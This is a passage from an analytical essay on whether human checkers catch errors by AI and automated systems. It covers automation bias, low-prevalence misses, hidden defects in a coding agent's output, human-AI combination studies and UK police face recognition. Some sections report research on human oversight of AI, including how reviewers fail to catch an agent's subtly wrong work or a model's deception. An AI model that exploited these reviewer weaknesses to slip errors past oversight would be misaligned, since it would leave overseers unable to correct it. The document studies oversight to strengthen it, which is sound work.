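AI developers are poorly placed to meet the conditions that Leveson and her co-authors identified. They do not fully understand how their models work, they replace them every few months, and they compete to sell them. A developer can still adopt high-reliability practices, and may need them more than an air traffic control centre does. But it could not cite the Berkeley studies as evidence that the practices would be enough. Its conduct under pressure would be better evidence, such as whether it has ever stopped profitable work because of a suspicion that proved mistaken, and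 what happened to the person who raised it.

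## How well people catch a machine's errors

Someone has to notice that something may be wrong before they can halt an operation. Organisations that deploy AI mostly rely on a person to notice problems by reviewing the system's output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI agents, systems that carry out a task over several steps. Of these, 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation.

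A human check has four steps. The machine produces an output, such as a diagnosis or a piece of code. A person may or may not notice a problem with it. The person then accepts or overrides the output, and may later learn whether that decision was right. The last three steps depend on the person. A tired reviewer may notice nothing, or may notice something odd but assume that the machine is right. A reviewer who rejects a correct output may never learn that it was correct.

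### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two errors that result from it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as the Patriot operator did in 2003.

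*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The product did not exist, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong so often, so the fall in accuracy may differ in practice.

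A 2025 trial with a real language model, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a smaller drop. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases, and they scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others. The errors lowered scores despite the training, but without an untrained group, the trial cannot show how much the course helped.

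People can fail to correct an error even when spotting it takes little skill. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed score of five out of ten. In one version the pupil deserved eight. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the score gave marks about 1.4 points away from the fair one on average, so they corrected only around half of the error. The gap was 22 per cent larger when the proposed score was labelled as coming from an AI. In the version where the pupil deserved only two, the label made no significant difference. An organisation that tests its reviewers on one kind of error may therefore learn little about how they handle the opposite kind.

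People can also trust machines too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although the two were not independent. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score did not improve people's decisions about pretrial release either, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

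### Rare errors

In most of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than one people would trust with patients or passengers. A more accurate machine's errors are harder to catch because they are rarer.

Part of the reason is that vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention, can decline within ten minutes of simple monitoring, according to earlier research cited in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*. But even attentive people miss rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in a simulated baggage check rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent.

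Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 29 publications on this effect. They separated a person's ability to tell a target from its surroundings from the amount of evidence the person needs before reporting one. When targets became rare, the ability hardly changed, but the amount of evidence people needed rose sharply, by 1.8 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

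The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When errors are rare, "nothing here" is almost always the correct answer, and each time searchers have that answer confirmed, they learn to expect nothing next time.

The people in these studies were searching images, not reviewing an AI system's work, so applying the result to AI is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Someone checking a machine that is right 98 per cent of the time is looking for errors that occur in 2 per cent of cases, and most of the rare-target conditions in the pooled studies had targets in 2 to 5 per cent. Making the machine more accurate may therefore make its checker worse at catching the errors that remain.

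Airports partly remedy this with software that projects images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something similar with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. Adding trials with a known target and feedback helped the students find the real targets without causing more false alarms. In a later experiment, however, this mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. An organisation can plant AI errors in the same way, but only kinds of error it already knows about.

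### Work that looks finished

An AI agent can hand over work that is wrong but looks complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a supervisor would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the code properly.

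Some tasks contained an obvious failure instead of a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but seeing an obvious failure seems to keep people alert only briefly.

### Adding a person to a machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = -0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07).

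Combining people with AI brought a gain of 0.46 where the people outperformed the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI outperformed them. In one experiment that Vaccaro and her co-authors cite, an AI system classified 73 per cent of bird photographs correctly, people classified 81 per cent, and the two together reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, the same design gave 73 per cent for the AI, 55 per cent for people and 69 per cent for the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

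A good checker can lower the accuracy of a very good machine if the checker's answer always prevails. Suppose a machine chooses between two answers and is right 98 per cent of the time, its checker is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 882, both are wrong in 2, and they disagree in 116. The machine is right in 98 of these disagreements and the checker in 18, so when the checker objects, the machine is wrong only about 16 per cent of the time. An organisation that always follows the checker loses 98 correct answers and gains 18, which lowers its accuracy from 98 to 90 per cent.

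It could instead send the disagreements to a third check that has better information. Whether this helps depends on how often the third check settles them correctly.

| What the organisation does when machine and checker disagree | Overall accuracy | Third checks per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the machine | 98.0% | 0 |
| Follows the person | 90.0% | 0 |
| Uses a third check that is right in 80% of disputes | 97.5% | 116 |
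| Uses a third check that is right in 90% of disputes | 98.6% | 116 |
| Uses a third check that is right in 95% of disputes | 99.2% | 116 |

The third check must be right in more than 84.5 per cent of disputes to improve on the machine alone, and disputed cases are likely to be hard. Accuracy cannot exceed 99.8 per cent, because nobody rechecks the two cases in which both were wrong.

An organisation can also treat a disagreement as a reason to stop, without deciding who is right. In the example, this would catch 18 of the machine's 20 errors but cause 98 needless stops. That would be worthwhile on an aircraft carrier in peacetime, where calling off a landing was always safe, but not in an ambulance service, where a delay can kill.

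### Newer models

Assuming that people's errors are independent of a machine's overstates how many of the machine's errors they will catch. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is being deceptive or an agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by the most common answer, were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 62.5 per cent or so expected if their errors had been independent of Sonnet's. Groups who saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, were right on only 20.6 per cent of these questions, although their overall accuracy barely changed. The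 researchers caution that this comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the drop.

People still offered something that a second AI model did not, because their errors overlapped less with a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than the errors of two models from different companies did with each other (0.60). Somebody who always knew whether to believe the person or Sonnet would have reached 78 per cent, but the researchers could not find a rule that did this reliably. Across the 260 configurations they tried, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

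*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, used confidence to choose between human and AI answers. This gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. The AI was about equally confident when right and when wrong, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed a person. On one question set, which resembles the worked example, the AI was right 98.3 per cent of the time and people's majority answer was right 81.7 per cent of the time. The researchers left this set out of the experiments on combining answers because the AI had so little room to improve.

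Assigning cases by the AI's confidence worked better in a fact-checking experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. With GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, this significantly outperformed the AI alone. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, they estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol the best arrangement would still send some cases to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

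*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, follows up the 2024 meta-analysis but covers only generative AI. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies, with small human audits. As in the 2024 study, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.35).

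All these averages count every error equally. Under the reliability condition, a checker who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops one fatal mistake may be well worth having. But the research on rare targets makes it doubtful that an ordinary reviewer would stop that mistake.

### How training and design change the result

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's driver-assistance software as an example of what happens without training. The software steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. Drivers often learn what such systems can do by using them, and new features can arrive in a software update with written notes and no test. Even Tesla's president at the time, Jon McNeill, wrote after a trial drive that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. American safety regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and concluded that the design did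 not keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts, but no training, and owners could easily ignore the instructions. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

Even a short warning can make people slightly more likely to notice an AI's errors. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93 per cent of participants who had been warned that the AI could err later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who had not been warned.

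Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, so their accidents are better evidence about design. Airbus's software stops pilots from exceeding safe limits, while Boeing's lets pilots override them. Kahn and colleagues judge that both approaches work when the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to crews. Boeing did not do so when it added software called MCAS to the 737 Max. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the pilots had not reacted as Boeing's safety analysis assumed.

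Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed measurements and the autopilot switched off. The crew put the Airbus into a stall and, amid many alerts, did not recognise it, even though a stall warning was sounding. Automation had made stalls so uncommon that pilots had little practice with them. Automation has made flying safer overall, but it can leave crews least prepared for the moment when it switches off and they have to fly the plane themselves.

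### What a useful checker needs

A useful checker needs independent information, time, skill, authority and feedback. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) traces the benefit of combining people and machines mainly to differences in what they know and how they err, and less to their overall accuracy. A person who sees only the machine's answer can judge little except whether it looks plausible. Asking people to decide before they see that answer reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The machine's explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task, but otherwise they can make people more trusting. Adding reviewers does not guarantee independence. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who all see the same mix of cases can develop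 the same bias, so their errors no longer cancel out.

In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, but a reviewer with a few seconds per case could not have found the defect or repaired it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

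How well people catch a machine's errors depends on their skill at the underlying task. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Reviewers who no longer write code may gradually lose the ability to judge it, which is a problem for an organisation that replaces its programmers with reviewers.

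In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The sub-postmasters knew they had not stolen the money, but they lacked the authority to decide the matter. The people with that authority found mass theft easier to believe than a software error.

Constant confirmation that all is well makes people miss more errors, so giving feedback in batches may work better. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed after three tasks. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of hidden defects in the next three tasks, up from 28 per cent in the first three, though practice may explain part of the rise. They were about as confident as before.

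### Oversight and blame

A person who cannot catch the machine's errors may still be useful to the company because that person can be blamed for them. Kahn and colleagues note that Americans usually hold the driver responsible for a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company. Yet regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's software in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part. If a manufacturer can foresee that drivers will stop watching, telling them to watch does little for safety, though it may settle who is liable. Kahn and colleagues also observe, however, that people often blame the software alone.

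The law can reinforce this division of blame. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an unequal division of responsibility between the companies that provide AI and the organisations that deploy it. Making a user aware of a bias is also much cheaper than redesigning a product so that the bias does less harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a stricter test, under which a person is responsible only if they understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. A reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs an hour would rarely meet that test.

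Defenders of oversight can reply that this evidence counts only against bad oversight. People and AI together did better than either alone on the bird photographs, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites image-classification studies in which passing cases between AI and people according to confidence gave better results than the AI alone. Researchers have also seldom tested the more promising designs. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI divided the work, although this finding is exploratory.

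The reply is sound for any organisation that has measured how well its own checkers catch errors. But one of the researchers behind the grading experiment told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". An organisation that counts human review among its safeguards could plant errors in ordinary work, at a realistic rate and without warning its staff, and publish the share its checkers catch. If they catch few, an assessor applying the reliability condition should treat the machine as unsupervised.

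## Face recognition in policing: handling false matches

Dietterich thought a police force could use face recognition at public events if its staff checked every match. He used figures from South Wales Police, whose staff checked matches. Cardiff University researchers followed the force from mid-2017 to March 2018 and published their findings two months before he looked up its figures. Their account is the closest thing to a test of his example.

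### From camera to arrest

The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* distinguishes three uses. In live recognition, cameras film passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In a retrospective search, investigators compare a picture of somebody they cannot identify, perhaps from a security camera, with photographs taken in custody. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs a person on the spot and searches for a match.

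In all three, the software turns each face into a mathematical description and scores how alike two descriptions are. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) describes how the force used these scores in live deployments. The score ran from 0 to 1, and the force set a threshold above which the software raised an alert. An operator in a van then compared the two images. If they seemed to show the same person, the operator sent officers into the crowd to ask that person for a name and identification. The officers then made an arrest or let the person go.

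A retrospective search is slower. In South Wales the software returned up to 200 of about 450,000 custody photographs, ranked by likeness to the suspect, and an operator looked through those for a possible match. A typical request took about an hour, so the operator had time to look up a candidate's address and past offences.

A retrospective search is slower than a live alert but not necessarily safer, because police have to check different things in each case. With a live alert, they already know whom they want and why, and a driving licence will often show whether they have the right person. A retrospective search gives them the name of a suspect. Only evidence about the crime can then expose a false match, because the suspect really is the person named in the database and an identity check will confirm it.

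### What the South Wales figures mean

Dietterich reports that in 15 deployments South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, "a false alarm rate of 91.3%". This is the percentage of the 2,685 alerts in which the software matched the wrong person, not the chance that it would flag an innocent passer-by. That chance is the number of false alerts divided by the number of innocent faces scanned. The force could not calculate it for the early events because the software did not count the faces it compared without raising an alert. The supplier, NEC, added a counter in November 2017.

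The police figures, as The Verge Today gives them, call these 234 alerts "true positives", which Davies and her co-authors define as alerts that the operator judged to be correct. Such alerts did not always lead to arrests, and police made 18 arrests in the live deployments they evaluated. Some people on the watchlists were suspects with no warrant against them. In other cases the officers who should have made the stop had been called away, or could not find the person in a crowd of red rugby shirts.

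Even the number of correct alerts is uncertain. For the 2017 Champions League final, the police counted 173 correct alerts out of 2,470, while the Cardiff team, using the operators' logbooks, counted 78 out of 2,632. Some operators had written down their reasons for every decision, while others had not recorded what they decided. A force with logbooks this incomplete could not show that its staff had checked every alert.

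### Why most alerts can be false

Accurate face recognition software can still produce a high share of false alerts. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the software detects 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 85 per cent of its alerts are false.

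| People on the watchlist in a crowd of 100,000 | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.8 | 10 | 85% |

In the last row, the software is as accurate as in the row above, but fewer wanted people passed the cameras. British Transport Police had an extreme case of this in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations in six months and got one alert, which was false. That made 100% of its alerts false, even though the software had wrongly flagged only one face in half a million.

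A force can reduce false alerts by raising the match threshold, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. South Wales Police set the threshold at 0.55 for the Champions League final, on NEC's advice, and the alerts overwhelmed the operators. The researchers found that 15 people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of the alerts. Thirteen of their photographs had not been taken in custody, and squints, smiles and tilted heads were common among the images that matched most often.

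The force then stopped using poor photographs, raised the threshold and installed a newer algorithm. By the Six Nations rugby matches of early 2018, operators judged 46 per cent of alerts correct, up from 3 per cent at the final. Dietterich had recommended looking for patterns in the alarms and vetting the photographs, and both probably helped. The evaluation attributes the improvement mainly to the algorithm and the operators' growing familiarity with the settings, but with so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. Nobody knew how many wanted people the system missed either, because misses leave no record.

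### How well the operators checked

The Six Nations rugby matches also provide rare evidence of how well the human check works. Operators accepted 22 of the 48 alerts. Officers arrested five of these people and stopped seven others who turned out to be the wrong person. The remaining cases had no clear outcome. So of the twelve cases with a known outcome, seven were false matches that had passed the human check on which Dietterich's argument relies. The sample is tiny, and the software is now old.

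The officers then questioned the people they had stopped and caught the errors that the operators had missed. Nobody in this group went to jail because of a false match, but seven people had to account for themselves to the police. When officers at these deployments had stopped the wrong person, they would invite them into the van to see the match, and the researchers found these encounters almost always friendly.

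The operators worked under poor conditions. Before the final, an NEC engineer gave them about three hours of basic training, and newcomers at later events got brief instructions from whoever had used the system before. They had to judge each alert before the person walked out of sight. At the final, the stream of false alerts bored and frustrated them. When civilian staff and police officers shared a van, the group often left the decision to the officers, so alerts did not always get a second opinion.

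Several of the staff who ran retrospective searches had developed a check that added almost nothing. After finding a possible match, they raised the minimum score and ran the search again, and they grew more confident each time the same face came back. The software had already calculated that face's score, so its reappearance showed only that the score was above the new minimum. They stopped doing this when a better algorithm arrived, because they now expected good matches at the first attempt.

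Davies and colleagues proposed calling the technology "assisted" rather than "automated" facial recognition, because people made the decisions. In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes draw on the two main British police trials to argue that officers' discretion partly determines what the technology can do. The same program can therefore be harmless in one police force and dangerous in another.

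### Recent deployments

Live recognition has since become far more common and, by the forces' own figures, far more accurate. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, reports 613 deployments in England and Wales between 2015 and September 2025, about three-quarters of them in the last two years.

| Force | Period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
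|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| British Transport Police | February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Essex Police | From April 2026, 22 deployments | 353,000 | 0 | 57 |
| Western Australia Police | 2026 trial | Over 905,000 | 8 | 79 in the first three months |

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had about one false alert for every hundred arrests, while South Wales had more than a hundred false alerts for each arrest in the Cardiff evaluation. Better software explains part of the change, but watchlists have also grown. South Wales usually loaded 600 to 800 faces, whereas the Met's list has about 17,000, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). A longer list is likely to include more of the people who pass the camera,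 which raises the share of correct alerts. It also gives the software more faces to confuse with each passer-by, so this benefit depends on a low error rate.

The Met told Reuters that officers recognised all ten false alerts as wrong and that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. If so, its checks work much better than those in Cardiff did, at least at the last step. But a stop can do harm even without an arrest. A community worker whom the system had wrongly identified was among those who challenged the Met in court in 2026.

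The Essex result is harder to interpret. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* takes it from an announcement by Corsight, which supplies the software. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British government institute for measurement, had found that Corsight's software wrongly flagged 0.017 per cent of faces with a watchlist of 18,000. At that rate, 353,000 faces should have produced about 60 false alerts. A regulator would want to know whether the police used a stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist, or dismissed some wrong matches without counting them. The last could have happened because 30 of the 173 alerts led to no intervention.

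A low count of false alerts also doesn't show how many people the cameras missed. A force could avoid false alerts entirely by setting the threshold so high that the cameras never found anybody. The Essex software found 89 per cent of the people on the list in the laboratory's test, but just over half when researchers from Cambridge University evaluated it.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the Met reported 10.5 per cent less crime there than a year earlier. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The arrests are a real benefit, but the fall in crime may have other causes, which a year-on-year comparison in one place cannot rule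 out.

### Whom the software gets wrong

Errors also matter more if they fall mainly on one group. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

Whether that is right depends on the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half were Black, at least eight of ten false matches would be of Black people by chance about 5 per cent of the time, but if a fifth were, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Police delete the data within seconds for people who do not match, which protects their privacy but makes the crowd's racial mix hard to establish afterwards.

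Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the testers know who is in the pictures. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the NEC software that the Met used. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false matches rose at lower thresholds and a statistically significant racial imbalance began to appear. The NPL's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63 on that system's scale. A force can therefore introduce or remove a bias by changing the threshold.

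Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that both studies of the force's software found it better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than anyone else, though only the Cambridge study found the difference significant. A wanted Black man would therefore be more likely to be caught than a wanted white man who walked past the same camera. A count of errors would not show this imbalance, because the matches are correct.

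The largest differences were in retrospective searching. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm that British forces use to search the Police National Database. The news site DIGIT reports false identification rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. A press report in the AI Incident Database shows that these figures are for one of the lower settings. At that setting, a search for a Black person was more than a hundred times as likely to return the wrong person as a search for a white person.

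The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests says that the bias appears "in a limited set of circumstances" and that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. It adds that a trained user and an investigating officer must both examine every possible match, and that police are confident these checks protect the public from the bias. The department has also bought another algorithm, which independent tests found free of significant bias at suitable settings. In November 2026 the department said that forces could introduce the new algorithm from 2027. Until they do, protection against the known bias depends on the attention of the people who use the software.

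### When a search leads to an arrest

The police inspectorate HMICFRS reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, published in November 2026, that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they must corroborate a match through further enquiries. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of the 779 database users in a Home Office survey thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

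Forces are also supposed to audit 1 per cent of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had appointed no auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none. So fewer than a third of forces could show they had done the minimum. Inspectors found few cases of officers relying too heavily on a match, but forces that keep such poor records would not know about all of them.

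When nobody corroborates a face recognition match, the wrong person can be jailed, as Kimberlee Williams was. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, recounts that a search wrongly linked her to bank fraud in Maryland. Police in Oklahoma arrested her in 2021 on a Maryland warrant, and she spent six months in jail before the charges were dismissed. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland.

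Several people could have caught the mistake before the warrant was issued. A reviewer could have rejected the match, or an investigator could have asked whether Williams was in Maryland when the fraud took place. Whoever approved the warrant could have asked what besides her face connected her to the crime. Once the warrant was issued, the remaining checks were of little use, because the officers in Oklahoma could confirm only that she was the woman it named. Each person in such a chain may reasonably assume that the one before has done the work, and the warrant makes a computer's guess look like the conclusion of an investigation.

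In April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, counted her as the fourteenth publicly known person in the United States to be wrongly arrested after a false match. Nobody knows how many other cases there have been. Britain has had such arrests too. Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against the technology, cites Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a London roofer who was taken to court.

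Detroit changed its rules in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, another victim of a false match. Its police must now have evidence independent of the machine's lead before they seek an arrest warrant. The *Eurasia Review* article turns this into a general test: without the algorithm's suggestion, what reliable evidence would connect the person to the offence?

The evidence used to check a match needs to be independent of facial resemblance. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and the larger a database is, the more likely it is to contain a stranger who closely resembles the suspect. If the software picks out that stranger, the same resemblance may mislead an officer who compares the two pictures or a witness who chooses from a set of photographs. Having more people look at the face does little to prevent this correlated failure. A phone record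 or a receipt from another city could also be wrong, but not because two people look alike.

### Alerts in the middle of a confrontation

Dietterich cited no trial to support his claim about body cameras. The South Wales work gives some idea of the obstacles, as the force's original funding bid listed body-worn video and a phone app among the uses it wanted to try.

The phone app was meant to send alerts straight to officers on the street, but it lost its connection without notifying users or delivered alerts late, and the force did not adopt it. Even in the vans, one researcher saw a gap of 90 seconds between a match and its alert. If an alert reaches a van operator late, a wanted person may walk away. An officer who relies on a camera to warn of danger could wrongly assume they are safe when no alert arrives.

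Faster software would fix the delays but not the false alerts. If a thousand officers each filmed a hundred people in a shift, the total would again be 100,000 faces, and software that wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of them would raise about ten false alerts a day. In a van, those alerts would go to an operator who has no reason to fear the person on the screen. On patrol, each would go to an officer who may be alone and has just been told that the person in front of them is wanted for a violent crime.

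One way to catch false matches is to send the camera's alerts to a control room, where staff would compare the images and look for other evidence before telling the officer anything. During an ordinary patrol, the officer could wait for this check. A force could also withhold the alerts altogether and review the recordings later to learn how often the software was wrong. Neither approach helps an officer who has to decide within seconds whether to shoot. Dietterich's claim therefore holds for the firefight he describes, but it does not justify banning face recognition in all body cameras, because some uses leave enough time for a check.

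A search on an officer's phone falls between these cases. The officer chooses when to run it, and can usually ask for identification first. Identity documents expose most false matches in live recognition, so people who carry none, or whose documents the officer does not believe, may have no quick way to prove the software wrong. A force that allows such searches needs a rule for dealing with such people, and the sensible one would treat the match only as a reason to make further enquiries.

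William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, expects the question to arise in more settings. In Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*, he notes that live recognition is becoming more common in body cameras and drones as well as in fixed networks.

### The rules police must follow

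Several acts and codes, rather than a single law, govern police face recognition in Britain. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* lists them, and they cover data protection, human rights, equality, police powers and surveillance cameras. Forces must also follow guidance from the College of Policing, which suggests that a false alert for about one face in a thousand is acceptable. By the arithmetic above, a force could meet that guideline even if most of its alerts were false.

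The courts have applied something close to the assurance version of Dietterich's rule, which requires grounds for confidence in advance. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reports that the judges saw no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, but found that the force had not done all it could to make sure it wasn't. The force brought the cameras back in 2023, after an independent evaluation. In 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's use of live facial recognition, ruling the practice lawful.

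Regulators have found that police run live recognition better than retrospective searching. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports that Greater Manchester Police received a "reasonable" rating for live use but only a "limited" one for retrospective searches, partly because it had no policy for using the national database. Protests and court cases have focused on live cameras in the street, although it is retrospective searches that have led police to detain the wrong people.

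In November 2026 the British government announced plans for a dedicated law that would require police to use independently tested software and to deploy live cameras only where they believed wanted people might be present. The second rule would protect privacy and also raise the share of correct alerts, since a crowd with more wanted people produces more correct matches for the same number of false ones. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. This would be a form of halt authority from outside the organisation, but it would take weeks or months, too slow to help anyone during a police stop. Webster has asked what powers the watchdog would have to audit and inspect, and whether it would have the money and expertise to use them.

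Merseyside Police have avoided deploying face recognition because of concerns about some 300,000 custody photographs, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Inspectors found that other forces were searching images they should have deleted. Of the forces discussed here, Merseyside seems to be the only one that has held back because of doubts about its records.

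### A reliable system can be unjust

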